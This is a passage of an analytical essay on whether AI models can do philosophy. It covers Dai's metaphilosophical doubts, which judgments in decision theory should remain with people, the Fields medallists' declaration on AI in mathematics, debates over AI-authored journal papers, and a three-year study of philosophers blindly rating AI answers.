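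In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai doubts that these tools are adequate, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and may not be safe to rely on when a superhuman system is trying to earn approval. Dai also objects to the goal of having AI do philosophy the way humans do, because people disagree so much about philosophy that many human ways of doing it must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody, reproduce the whole range of disagreement, or find a compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

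These objections stem from Dai's view that nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides such reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Dai fears that training a model only to evaluate ideas, and then searching for the ones it rates most highly, would leave out too much. There are few examples from which a model could learn to propose important new ideas, and the changes in how a philosopher thinks happen largely out of sight.

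For example, a model trained to imitate Dai's evaluations in 2009 would presumably have rated Dai's own theory, UDT, highly. To anticipate Dai's later doubts, the model would also have had to learn how Dai came to see certain problems as serious, and most of that process was never published.

Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its answer. The computer eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell whether the current one is final. If a model's answer after a million arguments is that the agent should pay, the next argument could still change that answer.

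One can object that people relied on good methods of reasoning long before they could explain them. Bentham's Bulldog notes that we know many things we can't directly verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. Bentham's Bulldog also notes that evolution gave us this ability without selecting for philosophical knowledge. Training might give AIs a similar ability. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AIs cannot do philosophy without a theory of how philosophy works, but it is less effective against Dai's concern that people would not know whether a given system had succeeded.

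A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building a variety of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against careful human reasoning. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could become more confident in them. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test. For example, before anyone thought of counterfactual mugging, researchers could have tested a theory on Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene case without checking whether an agent following it would pay for a prize she already knew she had missed.

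## Which judgments still fall to people

Every check on a model's answer leaves some judgment to people, such as which games to count in a tournament of decision theories or which intuitions to trust. People might keep a judgment because they are better at it than today's models, because nobody could tell whether a model had judged well, or because the judgment is theirs to make, as when it concerns what they value or want to understand. These reasons often appear together, but not all of them would still apply if models improved.

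The argument for leaving these judgments to people because they are more skilled holds only until models catch up. METR's finding that AI agents show worse judgment than experts on work that is hard to verify applies to the agents of 2026 and is weak evidence about later ones.

The difficulty of checking models' judgments is a more lasting reason to rely on people, because a better model can still make mistakes, and people may find them harder to notice. The difficulty would go away only if somebody found a reliable test. But it is a weaker reason than it seems, because nobody can tell whether people judge Newcomb's problem well either. Neither people's judgments nor models' should therefore automatically be final.

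Philosophers disagree about how much of their subject anyone can check. In the comments on the Daily Nous post *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Patrick Lin argues that people currently can't know whether most philosophical claims are true. Matthew Braham replies that much of philosophy consists of showing that something is impossible, that two claims are equivalent, or that a position amounts to the one it was meant to avoid. Decision theory contains both checkable and uncheckable claims. For example, anyone can check that a causal decision theorist would buy a box that loses money on average from the seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's thought experiment, but they can't check whether this refutes causal decision theory.

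However much models improve, a person's values and choices will remain her own, even if a model can predict her choices better than she can. That is a reason to leave judgments about her values to her, but not necessarily judgments about which acts are rational. If there is a fact about which acts are rational, people have no more right to decide it than to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Allan Gibbard argued instead that calling an act rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it. If he is right, people adopt a standard of rational choice rather than discover one, and they have a much stronger claim to choose that standard themselves.

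### Four tasks

| Task | What a better model could take over | What would remain with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | estimating which problems it can solve and what the solutions would affect | deciding what they want to understand |
| Judging a definition | finding cases where the definition gives odd results | saying what they meant by the original idea |
| Weighing an intuition against a theory | working out which intuitions each theory contradicts | deciding how much an intuition counts, if it expresses what they value |
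| Accepting an unwelcome consequence | finding the consequence and ways to avoid it | deciding whether to live with it |

People chose nearly all of the problems that models solved in 2026, but they might not be better than models at choosing. A model that knew the whole literature could be very good at predicting which problems would be fruitful, and people could compare its predictions with what happened. The model would still need an aim, because a problem's importance depends on what someone is trying to do. The five-and-ten problem matters a great deal to someone who wants to build an agent that reasons about its own source code, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know whether it is irrational to cooperate with strangers. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt favour publishing good AI-written philosophy, but they worry that it could drift away from anything human philosophers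 care about.

Judging a definition includes judging whether it is faithful to the idea it formalises. Suppose someone asks a model what a fair division is, and it proposes the Nash solution. The model could then look for cases where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions disagree, such as when two agents divide $100 and the second can receive at most $50. The person who asked has some authority to say which division is closer to what she meant. Her authority isn't complete, because people can misdescribe their own ideas and because other people also use the word "fair". Nobody has this kind of authority over a new technical concept, such as a safe Pareto improvement, because it doesn't have to match an idea that anyone already had.

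Weighing intuitions is harder to hand over. Suppose someone finds it obvious that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking gene case, and take both boxes when she can see that both are full. CDT contradicts the first of these judgments, EDT (without the tickle defence) the second, and FDT the third. If she gives the judgments weights n, s and t, and scores each theory by the total weight of the judgments it respects, the scores are

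CDT: s + t

EDT: n + t

FDT: n + s

The theory that contradicts the judgment she trusts least gets the highest score. A model could extend this calculation to thousands of cases, but the result would still depend on the weights. If her intuitions are evidence about a fact, a better judge might choose better weights, but the main obstacle is that nobody could tell whether they were better. If her intuitions express what she cares about, a model that chose the weights for her would be answering a different question. Models' own intuitions are a poor substitute for now, since a few dozen games changed Kimi's.

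Accepting an unwelcome consequence also involves a commitment to act on it. Someone who accepts UDT accepts that she should give Omega $100 and get nothing for it. A model can find this consequence, calculate its cost and suggest repairs to the theory, but she would lose the money, so whether to accept the theory is her decision. One person's theory can also guide an agent that affects others. If a company's AI agent commits to a demand that clashes with a rival's, people who had no part in choosing the agent's decision theory may suffer. They have a claim to a say too, so it isn't enough that *some* human made the decision.

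### Understanding as the goal

In mathematics, people have started to argue about what they lose when a model does the work well. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

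A famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could solve it only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, which would disrupt how mathematicians pass ideas to each other. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

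In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but not that understanding is everyone's main goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong.

Gowers agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, and the difference between those is 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but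 he understood the topic much better when he later met it at school. A model could have told him the rule in a second, but then he wouldn't have had the practice of finding it himself.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a more direct objection from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb completely. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since a truth can be useful to people who don't understand it. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have criticised their own institutions, which reward researchers for the number of papers they publish.

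Nguyen's point applies less well to decision theory. A mathematician can safely use a theorem she doesn't understand if somebody has checked the proof. But the only available way to check a model's answer that one-boxing is rational is to follow the argument for it, so people have to understand the argument before they can trust the answer. If someone discovered a better test, they would no longer have to. Many philosophers would still want to understand the argument, and a model can't do that for them, though it might be excellent for teaching them.

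### A person behind the words

Readers don't have time to follow every argument, so they need a way to decide where to start. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, argues that if a human expert wrote a text, that is evidence that its ideas are worth thinking about, and that this would hold even if a model had produced the same words. He agrees that authorship doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. But readers don't know whether an argument is sound until they have worked through it.

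Schwitzgebel also thinks writing a text is better evidence than approving one. Someone reading a model's draft easily accepts a word that is only approximately right, while an expert choosing her own words draws on knowledge she may not be aware of. Small differences in wording matter in decision theory. For example, "if she takes one box" suggests the evidential quantity V, and "if she took one box" suggests the causal quantity U.

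Dale Miller replies in the comments that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another commenter answers that published papers vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose that 30% of experts' papers and 3% of AI-written papers are worth reading, and that a journal accepts 80% of the good papers and 5% of the rest. The share of its accepted papers that are worth reading is

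Experts: 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

AI: 0.03 × 0.8 / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.33

If the journal accepted only 0.5% of the bad papers, the shares would be 99% and 83%. Strict refereeing makes authorship much less informative but not irrelevant.

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on skill, since he holds that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. If a model built up a better record than most philosophers, its name on a paper would therefore be a reason to read it. Eli Alshanetsky objects on practical grounds to requiring human authorship. Editors can trace plagiarism to its source, but they have no public way to verify that a person wrote a text. They would have to rely on authors' promises or their own impressions, which would favour authors they already know.

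Some statements also need a person to vouch for them because readers can't check them themselves. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* points out that people have to rely on each other's assertions, including reports of their own thoughts, because most are hard to verify independently. Decision theorists use such reports as data. When Nozick's friends told him that the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, he learned how the case struck them. A model that writes "this seems obvious" may only be repeating a common sentence, so theorists can't simply count its report as more data of the same kind.

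Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, goes further and argues that readers can't judge ethical inquiry by its output alone. Others hold that only the quality of the arguments matters, because ethics aims at truth. Loi accepts that this would follow if ethics did aim at truth and philosophers agreed on how to judge the arguments, but they don't agree on either point. Expressivists hold that moral claims express commitments instead of describing facts, so on Loi's account the inquiry depends on how people form and test those commitments. A tradition that includes Socrates, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche treats philosophy as something a person does partly to examine her own life. On that view, an argument that no person holds is missing part of what makes it philosophy.

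Loi wants authors who use AI to document which ideas were theirs, how the work developed and whether they endorse the result, so that readers with different conceptions of philosophy can judge it by their own standards. He doesn't conclude that philosophers should avoid AI. Models drafted much of his own paper under his direction, and he published a record of how they worked.

This argument works against anyone who treats evaluation by output as neutral, but a reader who thinks ethics aims at truth can still ignore the record. Loi also concedes that output may be enough to judge simple arguments with clear premises and valid inferences. Much of decision theory fits that description. For example, the proof that only the Nash solution satisfies its four axioms is equally good whether a person or a model wrote it. Loi's argument applies more naturally to someone who decides to pay Omega, because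 she is partly deciding what kind of agent to be.

### Publishing under a human sponsor

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt defend the view that Loi opposes. They argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, because the main purpose of a journal is to spread excellent work. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He admits this in his cover letter, but the referees accept the paper before anyone reads the letter. They expect most people to say that the journal should still publish it. If it doesn't matter that Bob was unconscious, it is unclear why a paper written by a model should need a conscious author.

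Eva and colleagues expect AI to be especially useful for noticing when philosophers are talking past each other, surveying large literatures, and proving results in formal areas, including decision theory. To keep people involved, they propose that every AI-written submission have at least one human sponsor, who would read the manuscript, check the citations and vouch for its quality before submitting it openly as AI work. Referees would then assess it as usual. Eva and colleagues oppose leaving the refereeing entirely to AI.

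They also recommend a limit on submissions, such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year. Some limit looks necessary, since a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics* reports in BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that some authors send in two or three article-length manuscripts a week. A limit would also make sponsorship more informative, because a philosopher who can sponsor only one paper a year has a reason to choose the best she has seen.

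A common objection is that a model can't take responsibility for its work. Eva and colleagues answer that the sponsor and the editors can, and that journals already publish authors nobody can hold to account, including anonymous and dead ones. Schwitzgebel's argument suggests a different worry, that a sponsor's approval is exactly the kind of after-the-fact assent he distrusts. A sponsor who had to defend the paper against objections, as a doctoral student defends a thesis, would give readers better evidence that she understood it.

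The Bob example assumes that referees can recognise an excellent paper without knowing where it came from. This is plausible for a theorem or a new decision problem, but less so for an essay that defends one-boxing, because referees may disagree about whether its main argument succeeds. A sponsor who signs the essay can take the blame if the argument is bad, but that doesn't make the argument easier to judge.

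In an undated draft, Eva and colleagues doubt that AI will write full-length papers worth publishing any time soon, but *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has since published Goldstein's article and then banned AI-authored work. Editors of that journal and several other leading ones will discuss a common response at New York University in April 2027, Weinberg reports. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that a single response is possible or desirable and would rather see parts of the profession try different policies.

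### Sixteen philosophers over three years

The study by Yibo Meng and colleagues found that philosophers drew sharper lines around philosophical thinking as they came to recognise AI's formal competence. It also compared the philosophers' opinions with their blind ratings of answers from people and AI. The early version, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure. Each year, the 16 participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish people from AI. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates, each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the anonymised answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had designed together.

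| Year | Model | Model's average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the model scored higher on all six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality. Its lead was smallest on originality, at 3.8 to 3.6. Yet in interviews that year, the participants denied more firmly than before that AI could really think philosophically. They had mostly resisted AI in 2023 and accepted it as a research assistant in 2024. In 2025, one argued that philosophy comes from embodied experience of the world, which AI lacks.

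The participants seem to have changed their standard. They chose the criteria, and after the model met them, they appealed to qualities that were not on the list. Weinberg mentions this interpretation along with the researchers' kinder one, that using AI made the participants think harder about what philosophy is. He suspects both are partly true.

The participants' complaints differ in how much support they have. One participant challenged a model's argument about free will and found that the model only repeated its earlier points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This complaint may be right, and the blind ratings could have missed the problem because the model answered each question in a new session and never had to respond to a follow-up objection. Researchers could test this with blind conversations. No answer, however good, could refute the complaint about embodied experience. That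 complaint may be a reasonable view of what philosophy is, but it can't explain what was wrong with the answers the participants had rated so highly.

The numbers are too small to support much more than this. Nine of the 16 participants were students when the study began, and only four were professors. The text implies that 12 remained in 2025, while the table of participants lists 14. The experts' average also rose by 0.46 over the three years, although they were the same eleven people, so the raters may have become more generous or the questions easier. And because each expert answered only one question, a few weak answers could pull down the human average. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error on their average would be about

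2 × 0.7 / √11 ≈ 0.42

The model's overall lead of 0.44 would barely exceed this margin, and its lead of 0.2 on originality would be well within it. Meng and colleagues say their statistical analysis is still under way.

The interview findings have some support from Ye, Moore and colleagues, who interviewed 21 professional philosophers and found that they did not consider language models useful for critical thinking either. But interviews can't show whether philosophers would recognise good AI-written work if they didn't know its source. GPT-4.5 is also far behind the best models of December 2026. Repeating the blind ratings with a current model would probably give AI a clearer lead on the written criteria, but that lead would not count against the view that philosophy requires a body.
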